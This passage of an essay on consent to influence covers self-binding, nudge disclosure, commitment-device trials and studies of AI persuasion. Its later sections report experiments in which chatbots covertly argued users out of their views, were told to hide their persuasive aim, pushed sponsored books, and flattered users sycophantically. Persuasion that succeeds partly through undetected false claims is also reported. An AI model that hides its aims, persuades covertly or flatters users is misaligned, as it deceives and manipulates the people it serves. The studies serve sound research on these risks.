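A person can also consent and then change her mind. Suppose Dana asks a friend to help her quit smoking. She warns her friend that she will probably try to call off the arrangement later, and tells her to take no notice. The friend locks Dana's cigarettes in a drawer and makes her feel guilty whenever she talks about smoking. Three weeks later, after a terrible day at work, Dana says the arrangement is over and asks for the cigarettes back.

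In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he begs, they tighten the ropes, and the ship gets past the Sirens. Few readers think the crew wronged him.

The social theorist Jon Elster used this story to analyse self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Elster's Ulysses isn't fully rational, since a fully rational man wouldn't need the ropes, but he isn't helpless either, because he knows his weakness and finds a way around it. On Elster's account, people bind themselves when they set up some process in the outside world to make it more likely that they will carry out a later decision. Dana therefore binds herself when she hands over her cigarettes, but not when she merely swears never to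 smoke again.

There is a good case for following Dana's earlier request. She made it calmly, after years of experience with her own cravings, and it fits what she most wants for herself. Her craving is more like the patient's fear of needles. She also foresaw this refusal and said what to do about it. If her friend gives in, Dana will probably regret it by Saturday afternoon. And if every later refusal cancelled such a request, people who know their own weaknesses could not get this kind of help from a friend.

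The case for respecting Dana's present refusal is also strong. In Enoch's example, a son takes away a dessert that his father, a committed dieter, insists on having. This brings the father's life closer to his deep commitments but still violates his sovereignty. Unlike the father, Dana had asked for help, which makes some difference. But people can usually withdraw consent. A patient who agreed to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Friday, even if she told the surgeon to ignore her nerves.

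Dana may also know something on Friday that she didn't know three weeks earlier, for example that the guilt is making her miserable, or that she would rather try nicotine patches. Ulysses's crew had wax in their ears, so they couldn't have heard him if he had shouted a warning about a rock. A friend who decides which of Dana's refusals are genuine has a lot of power over her. The boyfriend could also claim that his girlfriend's objections are just the weakness she asked him to ignore.

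Enoch describes a conscious, deeply committed Christian Scientist who, faced with death, gives in and asks for a transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it to him. This seems to favour the present decision over the deep commitment, but Enoch allows that the verdict may depend on other things, such as how good it would be for the man to go on living. In Dana's case, health counts in favour of her earlier request instead, so the example doesn't settle what her friend should do.

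How strong a reason the friend has to stop also depends on the method. The ropes restrain Ulysses without weakening his wish to reach the Sirens, and the crew can see that he objects. A guilt trip puts pressure on the person to drop the objection. Suppose Dana says the arrangement is over, her friend talks for twenty minutes about what will happen to her little boy if she dies, and Dana says in tears, "Fine, keep them." She may have renewed her permission, or her friend may have manipulated her out of withdrawing it, and neither of them can easily tell which. So the friend has a stronger reason to stop the guilt trip at once than to unlock the drawer at once, even though locking things away looks more forceful.

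### Competence to refuse

Psychiatry has a more serious version of this problem. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that when she becomes manic she stops sleeping, spends her savings and refuses help. While she is well, she can write an advance directive asking doctors to treat her when this happens, even if she objects. Such documents are often called Ulysses contracts or self-binding directives.

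If mania has left her unable to understand or weigh what the doctors tell her, her refusal doesn't have the authority of a competent one, and what she wrote earlier is a better guide to what she wants. The start of an episode is harder, because she may still be able to explain her choices well enough to count as competent, and this may also be when treatment could prevent the most damage. A critic of these directives would say that she ends up with fewer rights because she planned ahead, since doctors have to respect a competent refusal from any other patient. A defender would answer that planning ahead was itself a competent decision, and that she chose the warning signs in her directive because she knows what comes after them. The case for following the directive is stronger if it describes the signs precisely and an independent doctor confirms them.

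A craving for nicotine rarely makes anyone incompetent. If Dana can validly agree during a craving to let her friend hide her cigarettes, she can also validly refuse during one, and her friend can't treat her as competent only when she agrees. But Dana may be competent on Friday night and still be about to do something she has good reason to distrust. She made her earlier request for this situation, so her friend can't dismiss it just because Dana is competent. Her friend also can't justify following it by pretending that Dana is incompetent.

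Dana and her friend could have avoided much of the trouble by agreeing at the start that Dana could end the arrangement at any time, provided she slept on it first. The friend would keep the key on Friday and ask again on Saturday morning. A craving would probably have faded by then, while a real change of mind would be more likely to last. If Dana still wanted her cigarettes, her friend would have to hand them over. The friend would also have to avoid guilt-tripping Dana in the meantime, because her answer on Saturday might otherwise reflect only the guilt.

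## Experiments on influence that people are told about

Asking people's permission for a nudge is of little use if the nudge stops working once they know about it. The philosopher Luc Bovens assumed in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", although he also wanted people to be able to detect them. Dozens of experiments have since compared nudges people know about with nudges they don't.

### Defaults with a notice attached

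Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined the results of 23 publications with 15,855 participants. In the experiments, one group received a nudge with a message about it, and another received the same nudge without the message. On average, the message slightly increased the nudge's effect on behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If 50 in 100 people would keep a default without the message, an effect of this size means about 55 would keep it with the message.

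The extra effect may well not be real. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and three statistical corrections for this gave estimates of −0.09, −0.04 and 0.40, which differ even in direction. The average effect was close to zero for choices about the environment (0.01), health (0.05) and helping others (0.02). Most of the gain came from a miscellaneous group of studies (0.23). Bruns and colleagues suspect this is because several of the messages openly asked people to help the researchers, so people may have complied simply as a favour.

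These comparisons have another weakness. If a default has no effect, a message can't weaken it, and the groups with and without the message will look alike. To rule this out, an experiment needs a third group that gets no nudge. In the experiments that had such a group, nudges worked about equally well with and without a message. So telling people about a default probably doesn't change its effect much. The review *Transparency and nudging* reaches much the same conclusion, but warns that problems with these studies' methods limit what anyone can infer from them.

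Some of the best-known experiments are quite small. In 2018 a team led by Hendrik Bruns published three laboratory experiments on climate donations, with 333, 210 and 212 people, in Germany and the Netherlands. They belong to the environmental group, where the message made almost no difference on average. Steffel and colleagues (2016) supplied 11 of the 55 measurements of behaviour, more than any other publication, from American experiments that mostly had about 200 people in the main comparison. *Simple nudges that are not so easy* (De Ridder, Feitsma and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues on end-of-life care as one of several suggesting that people are not disturbed to learn that a nudge is present.

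The evidence covers a narrow range of influences. About 88 per cent of the measurements concern defaults, and nearly all come from online or laboratory studies in which little was at stake. Only two come from the field, both concerning food, and there the message made no detectable difference (0.02). The evidence is of some use to the firm that wants to enrol its workers in a pension, although a pension matters more than most choices in an online survey. Dana can learn very little from it about whether a guilt trip will work on her after she has approved it.

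### Why a disclosed default might still work

A default can work through inertia or because people take it as a recommendation. Bruns and colleagues report an argument by Michaelsen and Sunstein (2023) that a message about the default may affect both. It may weaken inertia by getting people to think about the choice, and its wording may make the default look more or less like advice.

Suppose that before the firm sends its letter, a worker stays in the pension because she never gets round to leaving. After reading the letter, she stays because she thinks her employer has looked into pensions and considers this one good. The firm's enrolment figures are the same in both cases, but in the second she is taking advice, which is a fairly ordinary way of responding to a reason. So an experiment can show that a default still works after it is disclosed without showing that it still works by non-rational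 influence. The firm might no longer be manipulating anyone. Such a result gives less support to Wilkinson's view that people can consent to manipulation, because defending that view requires cases in which the manipulation continues after people know about it.

It may also matter whether people are told only that there is a nudge or also how it works. Yavor Paunov's dissertation, *Transparent defaulting*, includes small experiments on both, with between 103 and 165 people each, and reports that explaining how a default works can make it more effective. The explanation seems to affect people's opinions of a nudge more than their behaviour. According to de Ridder and colleagues, people tend to be positive when they hear a nudge's purpose, such as helping them make a healthy choice, and more concerned when they hear that it influences them unconsciously. The firm's workers might therefore read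 an honest account of inertia, stay in the pension, and still say they would rather the firm hadn't used inertia to keep them there.

### Placebos that patients know about

A placebo given openly is in some ways a better test than a default, because a patient who knows that her pill contains no drug can't be helped by a false belief that it does. In the study that troubled Miller and colleagues, the women with irritable bowel syndrome thought they were getting proven drugs. Other researchers have told patients the truth, and in several trials these patients reported more relief than patients who received no pill.

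Open-placebo trials can't be blinded, because patients know whether they have been given the pill. In an ordinary drug trial, nobody knows who has the real drug, so hopes and disappointments are about equal in both groups. In an open-placebo trial, patients who get the pill may report feeling better to please a friendly doctor, and those who get nothing may feel let down and report feeling worse. This matters most for symptoms like pain, which researchers usually measure by asking patients. Doctors in these trials also tend to explain that placebos can help, which gives patients a reason to be hopeful. Even if the effect is entirely real, it resembles the guilt trip that Dana approved in detail, not the story about her son, which works only if she believes it.

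### Labels on AI messages

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Such a notice discloses who or what is speaking, which is different from disclosing that someone is trying to influence you.

A notice of this kind seems to do little on its own. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96),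 even though nearly everyone believed the label.

Other results differ on whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people know it is an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which a chatbot wrote all the replies but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no chance of changing its mind, and it persuaded them more. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports the opposite result from an experiment with 554 people, in which talking to a chatbot weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people took it for a human. Labels on images have a clearer effect. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image lowered belief in its implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.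 This makes sense, because a photograph is supposed to be evidence that something happened, whereas the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two kinds of disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label plus a card. The card said that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion and not to admit it, and it quoted the opening of those instructions.

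Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with the label, but by only 6.3 with the full card. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new, since 98 or 99 per cent of every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The card combined several pieces of information, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from learning the chatbot's aim and how much from learning that it had been instructed to hide that aim.

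The card comes close to the honest statement in Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test, and about half of the chatbot's effect depended on people not having read the card. After reading it, people also rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. But the chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence. It is sensible to give evidence less weight once you know it is one-sided, so the effect may have shrunk partly because people reasoned better. The remaining effect of 6.3 points is a better guide to what an honest persuader could achieve.

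A much vaguer warning can have a similar effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Most of them talked to a chatbot that argued against their political views, and some first read that AI models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Across the two experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60). In the second experiment, also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

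Shoppers seem harder to protect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 per cent did. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the books "Sponsored", the figure was still 55.5 per cent, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

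This might mean that the influence survives disclosure, but many participants don't seem to have taken the disclosure in. Those who had seen the warning and the labels scored only 35 per cent on average when asked afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted. Valid consent requires a person to understand what she has been told, so disclosure alone is not enough.

Salvi and colleagues also tested for later approval, in a way similar to the check Dana's friend might face. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. The researchers then explained the whole experiment, named the sponsored books and let everyone choose again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start. Most of those who had kept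 their book still wanted it, but choosing a book over a dollar is fairly weak approval.

The results for political chatbots look worse for the consent argument than the results for defaults, but the people in those experiments had good reason to resist, because a stranger's chatbot was, in most cases, pushing them towards something they didn't want. Dana wants to stop smoking, so she may not resist much when someone pushes her towards that goal, and she might be grateful for a warning that would make a voter suspicious.

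### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

It might seem from one recent experiment that openness makes influence stronger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
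- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The two conditions differed in much more than disclosure. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy, so the hidden persuader may have had few chances to argue, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time to fade. And a conversation can be openly persuasive without anyone explaining the chatbot's instructions beforehand. To find out what disclosure does, researchers would need another group whose members knew from the first day that the chatbot would argue with them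 whenever the policy came up.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument they don't want. But someone who wants to change her own mind can ask for the long, focused conversation that worked, and nobody needs to hide anything from her.

### Telling and asking

None of these experiments on AI tested permission. The researchers told people more or less about the influence, and then it went ahead.

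| What people saw | That someone would try to influence them | In which direction | By what method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Gallegos and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Only that it could happen | No | In general terms |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full card (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

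Of the about 500 people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full card, ten left before the chat began, compared with five of the about 500 who saw only the AI label. But continuing with a survey is not the same as agreeing to what the card describes. The silence of those who stayed wouldn't meet Hyams's standard for consent, since the card contained no question for them to answer. They had also volunteered for a study and may have wanted to finish it whatever the chatbot did.

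Asking permission might strengthen or weaken a tactic's effect. A person who has said yes may stop looking for flaws in what she hears, or the request may make her watch for tactics she would otherwise have missed. This is hard to test because people who say yes are likely to be keener than those who say no. To get around this, researchers could ask a large group of smokers which tactics they would accept from a chatbot helping them quit. A month later, the researchers could take those who had accepted guilt trips, tell half of them that the guilt trips were about to start, and ask the other half for permission. If nearly everyone in the second half agreed, any difference in how many quit would be due to the asking.

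## Field trials and surveys of people who ask to be steered

For more than twenty years, economists have offered people ways to restrict their own future choices. They have mostly used locks and penalties, which are easier to test than guilt trips. Their trials show how many people want this kind of help when offered it, and how those who accept it fare.

### Locked savings and smoking deposits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a small bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to test a savings account. Each client chose a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw anything until she reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its main attraction was the restriction on withdrawals. Most clients also bought a money box that only the bank could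 unlock, although the box was easy to break.

The bank offered the account to 710 people, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, savings in the group that received the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a difference of roughly 80 per cent of initial savings. This comparison includes the people who turned the account down, so the result doesn't simply reflect the self-discipline of those who chose it. The estimate is rough, though, and the average difference between the group offered the account and a third group, which the bank had only encouraged to save, could be due to chance.

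Half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year. But clients seemed content with the lock, since they renewed 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date. By then they knew exactly what they had agreed to, so the renewals count as later approval, though some may have been due to inertia, and a client with 100 pesos in her account had little to withdraw.

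Some of these clients may have wanted to keep the money from a husband or relatives rather than from themselves. Self-control seems to have mattered too, at least for women. Women who were impatient about money today but patient about money in the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to test a scheme closer to what Dana wants. The bank's staff approached smokers in the street and offered them a contract. A smoker who signed paid money into an account for six months, usually by handing it to a collector who came every week, and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if he passed and gave it to charity if he failed.

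Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 per cent) signed it. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in the six months before the test. A year after the offer, when deposits were no longer at stake, the bank tested as many people as it could find, giving them a day or two's notice. Smokers who had been offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which between 9 and 15 per cent had stopped smoking. That is a large effect for a contract that so few people signed. Still, 66 per cent of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. Several said they had at least spent less on cigarettes.

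### Phone limits

Many more people accepted help limiting their phone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. Some could also use it to set a daily limit for any other app. Once they reached the limit, the phone blocked that app, and in most cases they couldn't lift the block until the next day. This delay is much like the rule that Dana could end her arrangement at any time, provided she slept on it first.

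Nobody paid the participants to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept them until the last weeks of the experiment. People with access to the limit-setting feature spent 22 minutes a day less on social media, YouTube and web browsers than people without it, a fall of 16 per cent. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

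Take-up was high partly because the surveys walked people through setting limits to match the screen time they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues suspect that just offering the feature would have had less effect. So the researchers themselves steered people towards this means of self-control. People also sometimes accept such offers to please a researcher, or without much thought. This is less of a worry here than when people sign only once, because these participants had twelve weeks to drop their limits.

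The figures may not apply to today's apps. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that social media has changed considerably since 2020 and that short videos have become far more popular.

### Commitments that people break

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people on Mindanao an account that required regular deposits. Each saver chose a goal, a schedule and a penalty, which would go to charity if she fell three deposits behind. Of the 423 people offered the account, 114 (27 per cent) signed. By their goal dates, the 423 had saved an average of 429 pesos more than a control group, which had saved almost nothing.

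That average is misleading, because 63 of the 114 (55 per cent) broke their contract and paid the penalty, typically about a day's wage. More than half of them stopped right after the opening deposit, and 31 people lost everything they had paid in. The invented firm's pension also had a good average result and left some people worse off, but they hadn't agreed to anything, whereas the people here had signed a contract and chosen the penalty themselves.

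Emergencies such as illness or job loss explain little of the dropout. There were about three per 100 people per week, but 31 per cent of savers dropped out after the first deposit. If emergencies were the main cause, people would also have dropped out at a steadier rate.

John suspects that many people chose too small a penalty, since four in five picked the smallest one the bank allowed. An invented example shows how this could happen. A woman can put aside 100 pesos, which will be worth 120 pesos to her later. On the day of the deposit, however, she values the future only half as much as the present, so the 120 pesos feel like 60. She will save only if the penalty for skipping the deposit is at least 40 pesos. The penalty she agrees to depends on how well she knows this about herself.

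| What she expects the 120 pesos to feel like on the day | Penalty she thinks she needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (correct) | 40 | She signs and saves, or stays away because an emergency could cost her 40 |
| 84 | 16 | She signs, doesn't save and loses 16 |
| 120 | None | She doesn't sign and doesn't save |

In general, if saving costs *c* today and brings a benefit *b* later, and she multiplies later benefits by β (a number between 0 and 1), she saves only if the penalty is at least *c* − β*b*. People who overestimate their own β choose a penalty below this amount. The woman in the middle row does worst because she knows she needs a penalty but underestimates how large it must be.

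John's data fit this explanation fairly well. People whose choices about money strongly favoured the present, but who reported little temptation, were more likely to sign up and then fail. The measure of temptation was crude, because it relied on questions about imaginary restaurant vouchers, and some people probably failed because setting money aside caused arguments at home. But 71 per cent of those who had paid a penalty didn't sign up for a second round, which suggests many of them thought the first had been a mistake.

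People often fail with other commitment devices too. In John's review of earlier trials, only 20 per cent of people who placed commercial bets on their own weight loss won. But data-entry workers who chose contracts that cut their pay when they missed a target met it 97 per cent of the time. They had a lot to lose and had set themselves modest targets.

Most of these people seem to have understood the terms, as valid consent requires. In the smoking trial, field staff visited a random selection of smokers who had received the offer, and more than 90 per cent could explain that they would lose their money if they didn't stop. But many signers wrongly predicted their own behaviour. It would be odd to call their contracts invalid just because they broke them, since a patient who agrees to physiotherapy and then skips the exercises has still consented to it. The broken contracts are a bigger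 problem for the argument from benefit, because they show that people who ask for help with self-control can end up worse off for getting it.

A bank that has already run such a scheme knows how many of its earlier clients paid a penalty. If more than half did and the bank doesn't tell new customers, it is deliberately withholding a fact they would want to know before signing. Hyams observed that people tend to think this kind of withholding spoils consent.

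Dana could make the same mistake as the savers. If she tells her friend to go easy on her and mild guilt isn't enough to make her quit, she will keep smoking and feel guilty as well.

### Steering oneself

Hardly anything in these trials is manipulation, even on the broad definition. The savings account took away an option for a while, as Dana's friend does when she locks the drawer. The smoking contract gave people a financial reason to stop, because smoking could cost them 550 pesos. No one tricked these people or played on their feelings, except perhaps through the mild social pressure of the collector's weekly visits. The trials are good evidence that some people want help with self-control, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to be tricked.

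People can also change their own surroundings without any lock or penalty, by putting the biscuits on a high shelf or moving an app off the first screen of their phone. Some writers call this self-nudging. The person is both the nudger and the target, so she doesn't need to consent to anyone else's influence. She knows what she has done and why, and she can undo it. If Dana tapes a photograph of her son to her cigarette packet, she is nudging herself, even though the photograph works on her feelings. Once she lets her friend choose the tactic, she relies on the friend's judgment and honesty, and it matters what she agreed to.

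Giné and colleagues tested something between the two, in which bank staff offered another group of smokers a choice of frightening pictures, such as a blackened lung or a child on a respirator, to keep where they tended to smoke. More than 99 per cent took one. A year later, 40 per cent remembered the cards and knew where theirs was, 6 per cent were actively using it, and the pictures had no detectable effect on quitting. Accepting a free card commits a person to very little, and a smoker who finds the picture unpleasant can put it away. Dana asked her friend partly because a friend is harder to ignore.

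Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi came closer to manipulation with the pension plan they described in *Save more tomorrow* (2004). Workers agree in advance to use part of each future pay rise to increase their pension contributions, until they reach a limit or opt out. Among those who joined at the first company to try the plan, saving rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay over 40 months. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the people who joined may have been readier to save than their colleagues, so the plan may not have caused the whole increase.

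The plan relies on inertia by design. Thaler and Benartzi write, in a passage that the University of Rochester quotes, that it takes the tendency that makes people postpone saving "and puts it to use". A worker can leave by filling in a single form, but the plan works partly because many people don't get round to it. The firm with 100 workers could have done nearly the same thing if it had asked them first.

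People do sometimes agree to an influence that works by non-rational means, but it is less clear that they understand it that way when they agree. A worker who joins the plan accepts its terms, but she may never have heard that it depends on her failing to fill in a form. Someone who has been meaning to save for years might be delighted to learn this, while another might feel mocked by her employer. The plan also involves no lies, so its popularity doesn't show whether people would authorise a false story like the one about Dana's son.

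### Saying yes in a survey

The smoking trial suggests that approval in a survey is a poor substitute for permission. Before making any offer, the bank's staff asked smokers whether they were so addicted that they needed help to stop, and about half said they were. Their answers did not predict who would sign the contract. Of those who signed, 48 per cent had said they needed help, compared with 50 per cent of those who didn't sign. If the bank had taken that answer as permission, it would have bound about 350 people who turned the contract down when they had the choice. Many of them may have wanted a different kind of help, or disliked the idea of giving their money to a stranger in the street.

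Before the offer, 74 per cent of the signers expected to quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of the others. This confidence is a little worrying, given how many signers failed.

By contrast, the survey underestimated how many people would use the phone limits. Nearly a quarter of participants expressed interest in limits beforehand, but 89 per cent of those who got the feature used it. The feature was free, the researchers helped people set it up, and anyone who disliked a limit could change it for the next day. People's answers to a general question seem to be a poor guide to what they will accept once they know the details.

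Other people's approval is even less useful as permission. More than half of the participants in the phone trial felt they used their phones too much, but about 42 per cent didn't want to change how much they used them. In 2019 the American senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have required companies to set a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day for every user. The default would have applied even to people like the 42 per cent, who hadn't asked for help, although a supporter could cite the majority who felt they used their phones too much. An optional limit avoids this problem because each person decides only for herself.

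A majority's approval can still be useful evidence. Suppose 80 of 100 workers say they would like their employer to use inertia to keep them in a pension. If the employer can't ask a particular worker and knows nothing else about her, its best guess is that she would say yes. The survey also gives the employer a good reason to offer the scheme. But the majority's approval doesn't waive the claims of the other 20. Even the 80 may have approved with other people in mind, much as a smoker might support frightening pictures on cigarette packets because he thinks teenagers need them.

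De Ridder and colleagues reported that people can like a nudge's purpose and still worry about how it works. A survey that doesn't describe the method can therefore measure support for the goal, but not whether people accept the method.

Self-binding directives in psychiatry raise the same issue with more at stake. Suppose a survey found that nine in ten people with bipolar disorder wanted the option of writing one. Hospitals would have a strong reason to provide the forms and help patients fill them in. But the survey wouldn't justify a doctor overriding the competent refusal of a woman who had never written a directive. She might be among the one in ten who don't want the option, or she might want it and have decided not to use it.

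## Studies of how AI systems influence users and what users approve

Dana might ask an AI assistant, instead of a friend, to get her to stop smoking. Her risk would depend partly on how strongly it could influence her. She would also need a way to tell whether its influence was good for her, and the obvious test is whether she was happy with it.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against competitive and professional persuaders. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters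 helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that of a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
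| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. That restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

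The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the persuader had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05). False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones, so persuasion that appears rational because it offers facts may not be. When Dana agreed to hear ten warnings about smoking, one of them invented, she could keep count. An assistant could give her 37 in a quarter of an hour, and she probably wouldn't spot the false ones.

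This explanation rests partly on correlations, since the restriction changed the speed and length of the AI's responses as well as the number of claims it made. The experiments also provide little evidence about guilt trips, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information. An AI can be persuasive without being manipulative, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on policy, finance and health that separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes what people believe and do.

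Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A smoker would talk to her assistant far more often than the participants talked to the AI, and the study doesn't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Dana already agrees that she should quit, so it is also unclear how much she would gain from more facts. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already agreed with the policy, perhaps because their support had less room to grow.

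### Following an AI's advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in Britain and had participants talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their own problems, such as those with health, career or relationships. Two weeks later, 75 per cent said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, 60 per cent did so even when the problem was severe and the stakes high. But the advice didn't improve their well-being.

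This doesn't show that the advice was bad. Someone who has just taken up running may be healthier without being happier, and two weeks is a short time to feel the benefits of a new job. The figures for following advice are also self-reported. For Dana, a better measure would be a nicotine test after a year, like the one the Philippine bank used. One conversation is also quite different from a coach that a person chooses and uses every day.

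However, people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. People may be better at spotting bad arguments than false factual claims, perhaps because they can often find the flaw in an argument just by thinking about it.

### How people rate flattering models

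Researchers call an AI model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed more readily. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to do things like apologise.

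This doesn't show that the participants were wrong not to apologise, because the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel. A companion experiment used invented quarrels in which most people blamed the user, and flattery had a larger effect in the same direction. Both experiments measured what people intended right after reading or chatting, and some may have apologised later anyway.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic model found it more helpful than those who used a neutral one found theirs, but they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction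 is small, but ratings of the chatbot would not show this kind of drawback.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

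People may know that they are choosing flattery. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than the others, by 2.32 standard deviations. Preferring flattery isn't necessarily a mistake. After a terrible day at work, Dana might reasonably want comfort more than criticism. But her thumbs up would show only that she felt comforted, and she could feel just as comforted by an assistant that told her one cigarette wouldn't hurt.

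*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found less cause for concern. The study gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI. An ordinary model gave 63 per cent more arguments for the side the person favoured than against it. Even so, its users ended up further from their initial leanings than people who had no AI, and they were more accurate on questions with a right answer. This suggests that a flattering model can still give people useful points they hadn't thought of.

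Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a model they had instructed to flatter more. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which seems to contradict the other experiments. People may like some flattery but soon have enough of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average commercial one, while the other two teams compared a sycophantic model with one that flattered much less. People may also want a different kind of help with an investment than with a quarrel. A high rating can go with either good or bad advice, so we can't judge the advice by its rating alone.

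### Ratings of real conversations

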